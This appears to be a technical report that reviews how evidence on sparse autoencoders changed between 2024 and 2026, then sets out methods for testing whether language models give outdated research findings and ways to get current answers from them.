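The harmful-intent test was only one of DeepMind's reasons for making SAE research a lower priority. SAEs had disappointed in other practical uses, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models. They also had known defects, including missing features and latents that fail to activate on some examples of their concept. The few successes seemed either narrow or limited to discovering things.

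AxBench, the probing study and DeepMind's post came out within about three months. A co-author of AxBench later called the change of mood about SAEs shockingly abrupt. By this account, many people treated SAEs and mechanistic interpretability as the same thing from about May 2024 to March 2025, although little experimental evidence justified it. People gave little weight to negative results until influential SAE researchers began to report them. Many then gave up on far more than the evidence had ruled out.

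This is one critic's view of a research community and would be hard to test, but it fits the published record. The sweeping verdicts on SAEs came mostly from readers. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they did not consider their work "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm", and DeepMind's team kept using SAEs for some purposes.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Researchers rarely know a model's true features, so they judge SAEs by indirect measures: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how easily a language model can describe its latents, how well single latents detect concepts, and how cleanly editing the latents changes a fact. Korznikov and colleagues asked how an SAE would score on these measures if it were prevented from learning properly.

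They trained three restricted versions alongside the normal ones. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder's weights did. The third, which they call "soft-frozen", allowed the decoder's directions to move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

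The abstract gives these headline scores:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came mainly from the soft-frozen version, which can learn a good deal, so they don't establish that SAEs are no better than random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a strong match to a real feature.

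The fully frozen versions did worse on some measures. At one setting, a normal SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 60% for a frozen encoder and 58% for a frozen decoder. In causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. In one probing comparison, though, a frozen decoder matched the normal SAE at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

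These results count against the measures at least as much as against SAEs. Suppose students who attended a course average 90 on the exam and students who missed most of it average 87. The course may have taught very little, or the exam may mostly test things people already know. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but either way a 90 is not evidence of a good course. Similarly, a high interpretability score is not evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

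To test SAEs more directly, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, the two SAE designs tested recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all the features that produced them.

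The artificial data may have been unusually difficult, because features are generally harder to separate when they are more crowded. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, or one for every five dimensions. In a typical setting, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14, though nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma.

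The paper's conclusion is harsher in the abstract than in the final section. According to the abstract, SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the final section, the paper focuses on the measures, calls for more rigorous evaluation and describes the work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". This is closer to what the experiments support.

### An audit of the benchmarks

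*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE benchmarks. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance. The audit also tracked scores during training, since a measure of quality should generally rise as the SAE trains, and used artificial data with known features to compare the scores with how well each SAE had actually done.

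Two tests of SAE quality failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the model can still recognise the others. At its standard setting, its scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03) with how well SAEs had recovered the known features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting latents can remove a bias, such as a classifier's tendency to associate doctors with men. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that the untrained SAE was better.

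The remaining tests were more trustworthy but noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real. For the standard probing test with one latent, the threshold is 0.035. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-parts study is smaller, so it could be due to chance if those scores came from single runs. The study's interpretability gap, between 0.90 and 0.87, is larger than the 0.016 threshold for that test.

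Chanin's audit does not undermine the negative results on SAEs from 2025, because AxBench and the probing study did not use TPP or SCR. The most reliable test in the audit uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. But the audit weakens claims that one SAE design is better than another, because variants of the same design were hard to tell apart even with the best test. Developers may therefore have adopted changes that only seemed to help and rejected real improvements.

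SAEs also look better on Chanin's artificial data than on Korznikov and colleagues' data. For most of the trained SAEs, the average similarity between a latent and its matching true feature was between 0.56 and 0.79. These scores aren't comparable with the 9% figure, partly because Chanin's SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features and the average covers only the matched ones. But how well SAEs recover features seems to depend heavily on how the researcher builds the test. The 9% result therefore describes one artificial dataset and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about language models.

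### Discovering unknown concepts

Steering and probing both start from a concept the researcher has already named, so Peng and colleagues separate them from the search for unknown concepts.

One proposed explanation for the poor results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on known concepts is that an SAE computes its code from the model's activations, so the code cannot contain more information than the activations and usually contains less. A tidier version of the same information could still help a probe learn from few examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that benefit and did not find it.

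Peng and colleagues support their claim about unknown concepts mainly with two cases. In one, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful.

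In the other case, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which suggested that the model chooses the rhyme in advance. The researchers then intervened on the features, and the results supported this. They used a network closely related to an SAE, but one that predicts the output of a later layer instead of rebuilding its own input.

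An SAE's flaws also matter less for discovery than for detection. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract clicks, they can test this by labeling the headlines without the SAE. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it may still have led them to a true hypothesis.

The argument is persuasive, but less evidence supports it than supports the other side. Rajiv Movva was co-lead author of the position paper and also led the headline study, so the paper and the study are not independent. Few studies directly compare SAEs with other ways of discovering concepts.

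In the probing study, an SAE latent led researchers to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. Another latent revealed that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, which a classifier could exploit without learning anything about style. The researchers later found that logistic regression could have led them to the same problems, so these apparent successes were not unique to SAEs. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, which had learned from the faulty labels.

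SAEs also can't show that a concept is absent. Chanin cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features, so a second SAE may reveal things that the first one missed. Jørgensen and Hansen, as well as Korznikov and colleagues, expect training to favour frequent features, so a rare but dangerous behaviour might be among the last things an SAE learns. This is a serious problem for compiling a complete inventory but a much smaller one for finding new leads.

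### Auditing models for safety

Safety audits involve both kinds of task. An auditor may know that deception is a concern without knowing what form it takes in a particular model. Google DeepMind still uses SAEs, and Anthropic used them in its 2026 alignment assessment, which suggests that experienced researchers still find the method worthwhile. But this doesn't show how much SAEs add to what auditors would find by reading outputs and questioning the model.

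Sometimes auditors can name a concept but have no data that isolate it, a case that the division between known and unknown concepts doesn't cover well. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The auditors know that gender is the problem, but they can't train a gender probe on these examples because gender and profession always go together. With an SAE, they can read the labels of the latents that the classifier relies on and switch off the ones about gender.

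Researchers demonstrated this in 2024, but the result became less impressive when simply deleting certain words from the biographies also turned out to work well. Harder versions of the problem may not have such an easy solution. For example, when the user's beliefs nearly always match what the model takes to be true, it is difficult to collect data that show which of the two the model is reporting. Whether SAEs would help there is still unknown, and some researchers doubt that such cases will be common if auditors put enough effort into collecting data.

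### The position in December 2026

| Task | What the evidence supports | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Prompting works better. Well-chosen latents can come close to the LoRA scores published in 2025. | A test of SAEs and LoRA on the same new concepts |
| Probing for a known concept | An ordinary linear probe is usually at least as good. | A task where SAE probes beat strong baselines consistently |
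| Discovering unknown concepts | SAEs can suggest hypotheses that researchers then check by other means. They do not give a complete list. | More comparisons with other discovery methods |
| Auditing | Developers have used SAEs as one tool among several. Their added value is unmeasured. | An audit that compares results with and without SAEs |

Accurate reconstructions and easily labeled latents are weak evidence that SAEs let researchers read and control the concepts a model really uses, because SAEs with partly frozen components can score nearly as well on these measures. The enthusiastic view of SAEs from 2024, which usually relied on this evidence, is out of date.

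Saying that research in 2025 proved SAEs useless is an over-correction. That year's experiments compared SAEs with other methods on steering and probing, mostly with Google's Gemma 2 models, and hardly tested discovery. It is also wrong to cite the frozen-parts study as proof that SAEs learn nothing, because its fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing.

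## Testing a model for outdated findings

Anyone with dated records of several findings can check a model's answers against them. There is no published test for alignment research, so the procedure below draws on tests of retracted papers, customs law, research ideas and general knowledge. It starts with dates, because a model's training cutoff limits which versions of a finding it could have learned.

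### Comparing each revision with the cutoff

Three publication dates matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs): January 2025 for AxBench, by Wu and colleagues; March 2025 for Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent; and May 2026 for Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal of AxBench.

Each model's cutoff date should come from its developer. OpenAI's model card for GPT-OSS-120B gives June 2024, although Pęzik and colleagues list July. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, gives January 2025 as the end of that model's pre-training data. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives 31 August 2025 for that model.

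| Model | Stated cutoff | Could it know AxBench (January 2025)? | DeepMind's test (March 2025)? | The partial rebuttal (May 2026)? | Newest view it could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | No | No | No | The early optimism |
| Gemma-4-31B | January 2025 | Barely | No | No | The optimism, perhaps with a first doubt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes, but from thinner data | No | The negative results |
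| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | The negative results |

One should expect an enthusiastic closed-book answer from GPT-OSS-120B. The same answer from GPT-5.4 needs another explanation, because AxBench came out seven months before that model's cutoff. None of the four models can give the current view from memory. At best, they can report the negative results of 2025 and add that their knowledge ends there.

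The entry for Gemma is uncertain. AxBench appeared in the last days of January, so the pre-training data can contain very little about it, but Google's date covers only pre-training, and later training stages may have used newer text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the March result falls between Anthropic's two dates.

Some developers publish no cutoff. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists dates for six models and uses an outside audit's estimate of December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developer's summary of its training data suggests a cutoff of about May 2025, but the same audit's estimate is July. A revision published within a month or two of a model's cutoff should therefore count as "possibly learned".

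Newer models need the same check. The partial rebuttal appeared shortly after the 30 April 2026 cutoff given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that model was not trained on it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both training data and reliable knowledge. That model could have learned of the rebuttal, but only from text written in the few weeks after it appeared.

### Why recall questions are not enough

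The obvious next step, asking the model what each paper found, may be too easy a test. Someone who built a test of AI safety knowledge this way, from papers and forum posts, reported that models almost immediately scored too high for it to distinguish between them. To make it harder, the builder had to ask for details such as one small model's refusal rate in one condition of a reproduction, or one researcher's reply to another's comment on an essay. The builder thought questions that specific didn't measure anything meaningful.

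This report is a short forum comment with no scores or model names, so it is weak evidence of how much models know. But it fits the suggestion that models know a much-discussed field better than individual papers in other fields.

Even a hard recall test wouldn't show whether a model repeats outdated findings, because the correct answer to a recall question stays the same after later work revises the finding. For example, the answer to "What did Wu and colleagues conclude about sparse autoencoders?" is the same in December 2026 as it was in February 2025. A model could describe every paper on emergent abilities correctly and still tell a user that the 2022 claim, or the 2023 rebuttal, is the current view.

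One recall question per finding is still worth asking first, to check whether the model knows about the finding at all. If a model cannot describe AxBench, it has no version of the finding that could be outdated, so the scorer should record "unknown" instead of "outdated".

### Six questions about one finding

The wording of a question affects which version of a finding a model gives, so each finding needs several questions. The set below is about steering with SAEs. The third column is the scorer's answer key, as of December 2026, and the last column shows typical faults. All the answers are invented.

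| Form | Question | Answer that deserves full marks | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | What do researchers know about using sparse autoencoders to steer language models? | It can work, but prompting works better. Much depends on the choice of features: in 2026, well-chosen ones came close to LoRA's published scores. | "They give researchers precise control over what a model writes." |
| Neutral claim | Is this claim true, partly true, false or disputed? "Sparse autoencoders are a good tool for steering language models." | Partly true, with the comparison to prompting. "Disputed" is acceptable with the same reasons. | "True" or "false" with no qualification |
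| Presupposes the old claim | Why are sparse autoencoders the best way to control what a model writes? | They aren't. Prompting did better in the tests of 2025 and 2026. | A list of reasons why they are the best |
| Presupposes total refutation | Why did sparse autoencoders turn out to be useless for steering? | They didn't. Poor labels explain part of their low scores in 2025, and better-chosen features did much better. | A list of reasons why they are useless |
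| Dated | As of December 2026, how do sparse autoencoders compare with other ways of steering a model? | The same content as for the open question, with May 2026 as the date of the newest evidence. | The results of 2025, presented as the position in December 2026 |
| Names the revising paper | What did Jørgensen and Hansen report about AxBench in 2026? | Features chosen with labelled data steered nearly as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. | "They confirmed that sparse autoencoders fail." |

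The open question is closest to what ordinary users ask, so the main result of the test should come from it. The neutral claim needs "partly true" and "disputed" among its options, because a model limited to "true" or "false" would have to answer wrongly about most revised findings. Asking about the newer claim in a separate conversation also helps. Davidson and colleagues found that models could accept both the old answer and the new one, and a single question would miss that.

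The two leading questions test whether a model corrects a mistaken user, which can be harder than answering a plain question. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with questions built from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Later documents amend earlier ones, so the right duty rate depends on the date. The models were better at finding the right version of a rule than at rejecting a wrong one. When the question came with a misleading preamble based on the wrong version, accuracy reached only 26.7%. The best model averaged 68.5% over all eight types of task.

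Customs law is in some ways a harder case than alignment research, because the documents mix Bengali and English and bury the rates in tables. But the trouble rejecting a false premise probably isn't specific to customs law.

The question that names the revising paper should leave out its title. Jørgensen and Hansen's title includes the words "Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines", so a model that had never seen the paper could guess half the answer. The scorer should look for details that such a model couldn't guess, such as the use of labelled data and the remaining gap to prompting.

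A model may also recognise a revision by name without being able to recall it unprompted. Gao and colleagues had models try to work out the main idea of a recent paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. The models often failed to think of the idea themselves but pursued it quickly when it appeared in a survey of possible approaches. Replacing a plausible decoy in the survey with the real idea raised GPT-OSS-120B's final score by 1.08 points on a ten-point scale, but raised the stronger GPT-5.4's by only 0.16. So weaker models may show a larger gap between their answers to the open question and to the one that names the paper.

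The pattern across all six answers is more informative than any single answer. If all six give the old view, the cutoff table shows whether the revision could have been in the model's training data. If the model agrees with both leading questions, it is mostly repeating the user's view, so neither answer shows what it learned in training.

Each question needs a new conversation, because the one that names the revising paper would give away the answer to the others.

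### Controls

If a test included only revised findings, a model could score well by adding "later work has questioned this" to every answer. To prevent this, the test also needs controls, both findings that still stand and revisions that never happened.

Results that still stand are easy to find. For example, nobody has overturned Turpin and colleagues' 2023 result on biased prompts, and Farquhar and colleagues' proof about contrast-consistent search will not become outdated. The scorer asks about these results in the same forms as the others, including "Why did later work overturn this?", and gives full marks to an answer that says later work did not overturn the result.

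To test a model with an invented revision, the tester makes up a paper and asks a question about it, such as "What errors did Lindqvist and Amadi find in AxBench in their 2025 replication?" The model should answer that it knows of no such replication. Before using the question, the tester has to search for the invented names and claim, in case a similar paper exists.

A question about an invented replication should match the wording of a real question as closely as possible. Gao and colleagues did something similar in their surveys, where the version with the paper's main idea and the version with the decoy differed in a single line. Models asked about the decoy in 29 to 52% of games when the survey listed it and in 7 to 19% when it did not, so a plausible suggestion influences what models pursue. A model that describes the invented replication as confidently as the real one should get little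 credit for describing the real one.

The number of controls depends on how rare false alarms are. At the rate of about 0.1% that Thelwall found for plain questions about sound papers, 20 controls would almost certainly produce no false alarms. Even so, a clean result on 20 controls would not show that false alarms are rare. A model with a false-alarm rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20:

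(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Leading questions should produce more false alarms, as they seem to have done in the test where chatbots flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers. A few dozen controls are enough to detect a problem of that size.

### Running the test

The tester should run every question with search off, to see what the model learned, and again with search on, to see what a user of the product would get. Sobhani and colleagues also tested models with the correct documents supplied alongside the question. The models often kept to a confident answer from memory when the documents contradicted it. If a model still gives the outdated view with the revising paper in its prompt, a better search engine will not help, because the model already has access to the correction.

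The supplied text has to be current too, because old passages can pull a model towards old answers. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions from a 2019 benchmark, using questions whose answers can change over time. Without the benchmark's background passages, the model matched current facts 2.67 percentage points more often than it matched the benchmark's official answers. With the passages, it matched current facts 12.22 points less often than the official answers.

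The record of a test should name the exact version of the model. Anthropic's dated model names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, each refer to a fixed version. Its short names switch to a newer version, typically within a week of that version's release, so a tester who uses a short name could start with one model and finish with another. The record should also include the date of the test, the settings and any system prompt, particularly one that states the current date.

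Hammer and colleagues found that a model can give different answers to the same question, so one sample is not enough. Five answers per question are a reasonable minimum, and the scorer can mark the model as outdated on a finding if at least three of the five answers are outdated.

Repeats make the verdict on each finding more reliable, but they do not add findings. With n findings, m answers to each and a correlation ρ between answers about the same finding, the answers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

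effective number = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a tester collects five answers on each of 20 findings, and answers about the same finding usually agree (ρ = 0.8), the 100 answers provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. Treating all 100 as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### Scoring the answers

The scorer compares each answer with the dated key and should not know which model wrote it. Mixing the answers from different models and removing the model names is usually enough. It is harder to hide whether search was on, because answers written with search on contain links.

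The four faults in an answer need separate rates, and the rates have different denominators.

| Fault | How the scorer recognises it | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Revision not learned | Old view in the open answer, and no correct account of the revising work under any form | Revised findings |
| Revision left out | Old view in the open answer, but a correct account when the question names the revising work | Revised findings |
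| Over-correction | The answer treats the finding as refuted | Findings that later work only narrowed, or that researchers still dispute |
| Invented revision | The answer reports a correction, retraction or paper that does not exist | Controls |

The rate of outdated answers is the sum of the rates for revisions not learned and revisions left out. A single score for all four faults would hide the trade-off between them, because a model can lower its rate of outdated answers by casting doubt on every finding, and this would show only in the rates for over-correction and invented revisions.

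Answers that come with a warning are hard to score. "As of early 2025, simple baselines did better, and this may have changed" is not strictly outdated, because it does not present the old view as current. But a model could attach the same warning to every answer. The scorer should accept a warning only if it gives a date for the specific claim, and should check how often the model gives one on the controls, which are findings that still stand. If it warns just as often on those, the warnings don't help the user tell which findings are outdated.

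A person who knows the field makes the best judge, but the number of answers to grade grows quickly. Asking six questions about each of 20 findings, five times with search on and five times with it off, produces 1,200 answers per model before any controls. Most testers will need to use language models as judges and have people check a sample.

A language model used as a judge may also be out of date. If its knowledge ends in 2025, it may mark a correct answer about the 2026 rebuttal as a fabrication even when it is given the answer key, much as Sobhani and colleagues' models sometimes relied on memory instead of the supplied text. Narrow questions reduce this risk. "Does the answer say that prompting steers better than sparse autoencoders?" depends less on the judge's own opinion than "Is this answer correct?"

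Sobhani and colleagues scored most of their free-form answers with a panel of three models from different developers. Each model answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each answer, and an ordinary program took the majority vote and calculated the score. Two experts rescored the same answers and agreed with the panel 94% of the time on average. If the answer key contained a single date, an answer with the wrong date scored zero, even if the rest was accurate.

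That rule suits customs law, where a new rate applies from a stated day. Research findings rarely change on a particular day, so a rule about dates would be too strict. An equivalent rule for findings would give an answer no credit for accurate details if it presents the old view as current.

Judges also differ in how generously they score. In Gao and colleagues' panel of three models, Gemma-4-31B rated answers from other model families about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than the other two judges did. Each judge also favoured its own family by 0.17 to 0.33 points, but this had little effect on the main results, which changed by at most 0.08 points when the related judge was left out. The same panel should score every model in a comparison, because differences in generosity between judges would otherwise greatly affect the results.

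Once people have checked a sample, the tester can correct for the judges' mistakes. Let h be the share of outdated answers that the judges catch and f the share of sound answers that they wrongly call outdated. Then:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

If the judges catch 90% of outdated answers and wrongly flag 10% of the others, an observed rate of 35% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%. With the same judges, a model that never gave an outdated answer would still appear to do so 10% of the time.

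### What 20 findings can show

Suppose a tester asks one model the open question about 20 revised findings with search off, and the answers to 7 are outdated. The rate is 7/20, or 35%. With p for the rate, n for the number of findings and z = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here that is (0.35 + 0.096 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or from 18% to 57%.

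The test therefore shows that this model has a real problem, since a model that was outdated on only 5 or 10% of such findings would be unlikely to produce this result. Whether the true rate is above or below half is still unclear. The tester would need roughly 90 findings to narrow the interval to about 10 points on either side, and roughly 350 to narrow it to 5. Alignment research may not have 350 revised findings with a well-documented history.

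Comparing models is harder still. Imagine that a second model gives outdated answers on only 3 of the same 20 findings. That looks like a large improvement, but most of the findings do not help to separate the models, because both get them right or both get them wrong. At best, the second model's three failures are all among the first model's seven, which leaves four findings where only the first model fails. If the two models were equally good, all four would still point the same way fairly often:

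2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125

A probability of one in eight is too high to rule out chance. If every finding that separates the two models favors the same one, it takes six such findings for the probability to fall below the usual 5% (2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03). The same calculation applies when comparing one model with search off and on. If search corrected six outdated answers and made no correct answers wrong, the tester could be fairly confident that it helped.

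The interval also assumes that the 20 findings are a random sample of revised findings, which they almost never are. Testers choose cases they have heard of, which probably also appear more often in models' training data, so the true rate for obscure findings could be well above 57%. If a tester cares only about these 20 findings, the sampling interval is irrelevant because there is no larger group to estimate.

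The list of the seven outdated findings is more useful to most readers than the percentage. Someone who relies on the model for questions about written reasoning, for example, needs to know whether that topic is on the list.

### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key reflects what was known on one date, so current answers start to count as wrong if nobody updates it. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a 2023 benchmark question about the world's most populous country. The official answer is China, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses the point.

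They examined five widely used benchmarks and picked out the questions whose answers can change over time. In July 2025 they looked up the current answers on the web and compared them with the official ones. They then counted how often a model gave the current answer and the benchmark marked it wrong. These are the shares of the time-sensitive questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Benchmark | Released | Official answer out of date | Current answer marked wrong |
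|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 22% |

The problem is real, but the exact figures are questionable. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so random answers would be wrong only about half the time, which makes 64% suspiciously high. In a manual check of 105 questions, about a tenth of the answers from the web were wrong.

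The figures for Natural Questions are also odd. A current answer can be marked wrong only if the official answer is out of date, so the last column can never exceed the one before it. For Natural Questions the two columns are almost equal, which would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to nearly every question whose official answer was out of date. That is hard to believe of a model whose training data ended in October 2023. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from web pages, so its answers may match the reference partly because both reflect the same tendencies and errors.

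One suggestion is that outdated answer keys penalise newer models more, because these models give up-to-date answers more often, but the evidence is thin. Llama 3.2 3B came out after GPT-4o-mini, yet outdated keys marked its correct answers wrong on only about 10% of the questions. The effect may be largest for models with more knowledge, rather than for newer ones.

An outdated answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a key written in June 2025 covers 20 alignment findings, and the accepted answers to 5 of them have changed by December 2026. A model that answers perfectly as of June 2025 would score 20 on the old key, while a model that answers perfectly as of December 2026 would score 15. With an updated key, the scores would be swapped.

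| | Score with the June 2025 key | Score with the December 2026 key |
|---|---|---|
| Model with knowledge up to June 2025 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Model with knowledge up to December 2026 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Anyone still using the old key would recommend the outdated model.

The remedy is to give every entry in the key a date and to keep the old entries when adding new ones. Sobhani and colleagues treat customs rules this way: an earlier version stays correct for the period in which it applied. For steering with SAEs, the entries might be:

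| Version of the key | Accepted answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Turning up a feature can change what a model writes. Nobody has compared this with simpler methods on a large scale. | First entry |
| June 2025 | Simple baselines, above all prompting, steer better than SAEs. | AxBench, January 2025 |
| December 2026 | Prompting still steers better. Well-chosen features come close to LoRA's published scores. | Partial rebuttal, May 2026 |

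Keeping the old entries lets the tester score each answer twice, against the current entry and against the entry nearest the model's cutoff. GPT-5.4's cutoff falls between the second and third entries. If its answer is that simple baselines do better, that is wrong by the December 2026 entry but right by the June 2025 entry, so the model's cutoff explains the error. If its answer repeats the enthusiastic view of 2024, it is wrong by both entries, and the cutoff doesn't explain the error.

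Each entry should also list its sources, with their versions, and the date someone last checked for newer work. Some entries need checking more often than others. The entry on steering, for example, relies mainly on two papers, and a single new comparison of SAEs with LoRA could change it.

The tester should settle the key before seeing any answers, as Gao and colleagues did with their surveys. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to adjust a borderline entry after a favourite model fails it. If the key turns out to be wrong, the tester should correct it in a new version and rescore the stored answers, so it helps to keep every answer in full and not just its score. A published result should name the versions of both the key and the model.

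If the answer key is published, it may end up in the training data of later models. Those models would then give current answers about the 20 findings, but their scores would no longer indicate how they handle other findings. Testers could check for this by keeping some of the 20 private and comparing a model's scores on the private and published ones.

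## Getting a current answer from a model

The easiest way to get a current answer is to ask a better question. Having the model search or giving it documents takes more effort, because someone has to check the sources. Changing what the model has learned takes the most effort, and usually only the developer can do it.

### Putting a date in the question

A date can help only when the model has learned both versions of a finding and tends to give the older one.

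Hossain and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of old and new office-holders' names, tried two additions to the plain question. Starting with a year ("In 2022:") made the newer name more probable in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42%. Where there was no conflict, adding the year left 93 to 98% of the answers unchanged.

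These percentages overstate how much including the date helps. A record counted as a conflict only if a dated question had already produced the newer name, so a second dated question was likely to succeed too. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, including the year produced the newer name only 1 to 15% of the time. These were base models, which often continued the text without naming anyone, so a chatbot might do better.

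Adding "as of December 2026" to a prompt is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't guarantee a current answer. Every prompt in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) stated the date. When the date given was 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a light model from OpenAI, searched the web and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

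### Asking what later work found

A second question could be "What later work has questioned, narrowed or defended this finding?" This helps because models seem to often omit revisions they have information about. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps. About 19% of the human citations disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the authors' own, compared with 11 to 17% of the models' citations. Where the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supportive one in 12.5 to 31% of cases.

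The models also tended to choose older and more heavily cited papers, especially for contrasting citations, where people more often cite recent, little-known work. If the models do the same when answering questions, they will tend to cite a famous early critique, such as the 2023 "mirage" paper on emergent abilities, and miss the later replies.

The question should include "defended" because asking only for errors invites over-correction, as Thelwall's question about "clear errors" did. A model may also name critics who don't exist. Liu and colleagues matched 87% of the human references to a bibliographic database but only 40 to 82% of the models', and they attribute the gap to invented or garbled references.

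The question also shouldn't reveal the answer the user expects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt suggested a wrong hypothesis before the agent searched. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. By an approximate measure, one model adopted the wrong hypothesis 45% of the time even after opening evidence against it. Correct suggestions generally helped, but a user checking a finding doesn't know whether their suggestion is correct.

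### Opening the latest source

Search can help with the other causes of lag: a revision after the cutoff, an early effective cutoff, or a correction that was rare in the training text. Walters and colleagues tested search on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and companies' finances. A fixed set of search results raised accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 points.

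The models often answered from search snippets without opening a page. In its normal product, Luna did this in 54% of the cases where it searched. Across seven model set-ups with fixed results, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

That comparison could partly reflect which questions led models to open a page. A more direct test used about 50 claims about athletes. Gemma-4-31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B endorsed it 16 times when it had to find the page, and still did so 8 times when the page was in the prompt.

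A user should therefore ask for the latest dated source and open it. In one part of the study, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 attached to current ones. Opening the page would have exposed most of the errors. It might not have exposed the one about PayPal, because Luna cited an old article on the company's own site and the user would have had to notice its date.

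Repeating the whole question after the model opens a page can also help. In a task of finding the one outdated line in a list of facts, this corrected 41 of 157 failures.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. A dead link was not necessarily invented, since most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once worked.

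### Why a search can miss the critics

Many search tools turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This method, called dense retrieval, is good at matching topics but poor at telling agreement from disagreement. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) created about 63,000 pairs by editing passages to support the opposite claim. Two dense retrievers were near chance at telling the original from the edited version. BM25, an older keyword-based method, did substantially better.

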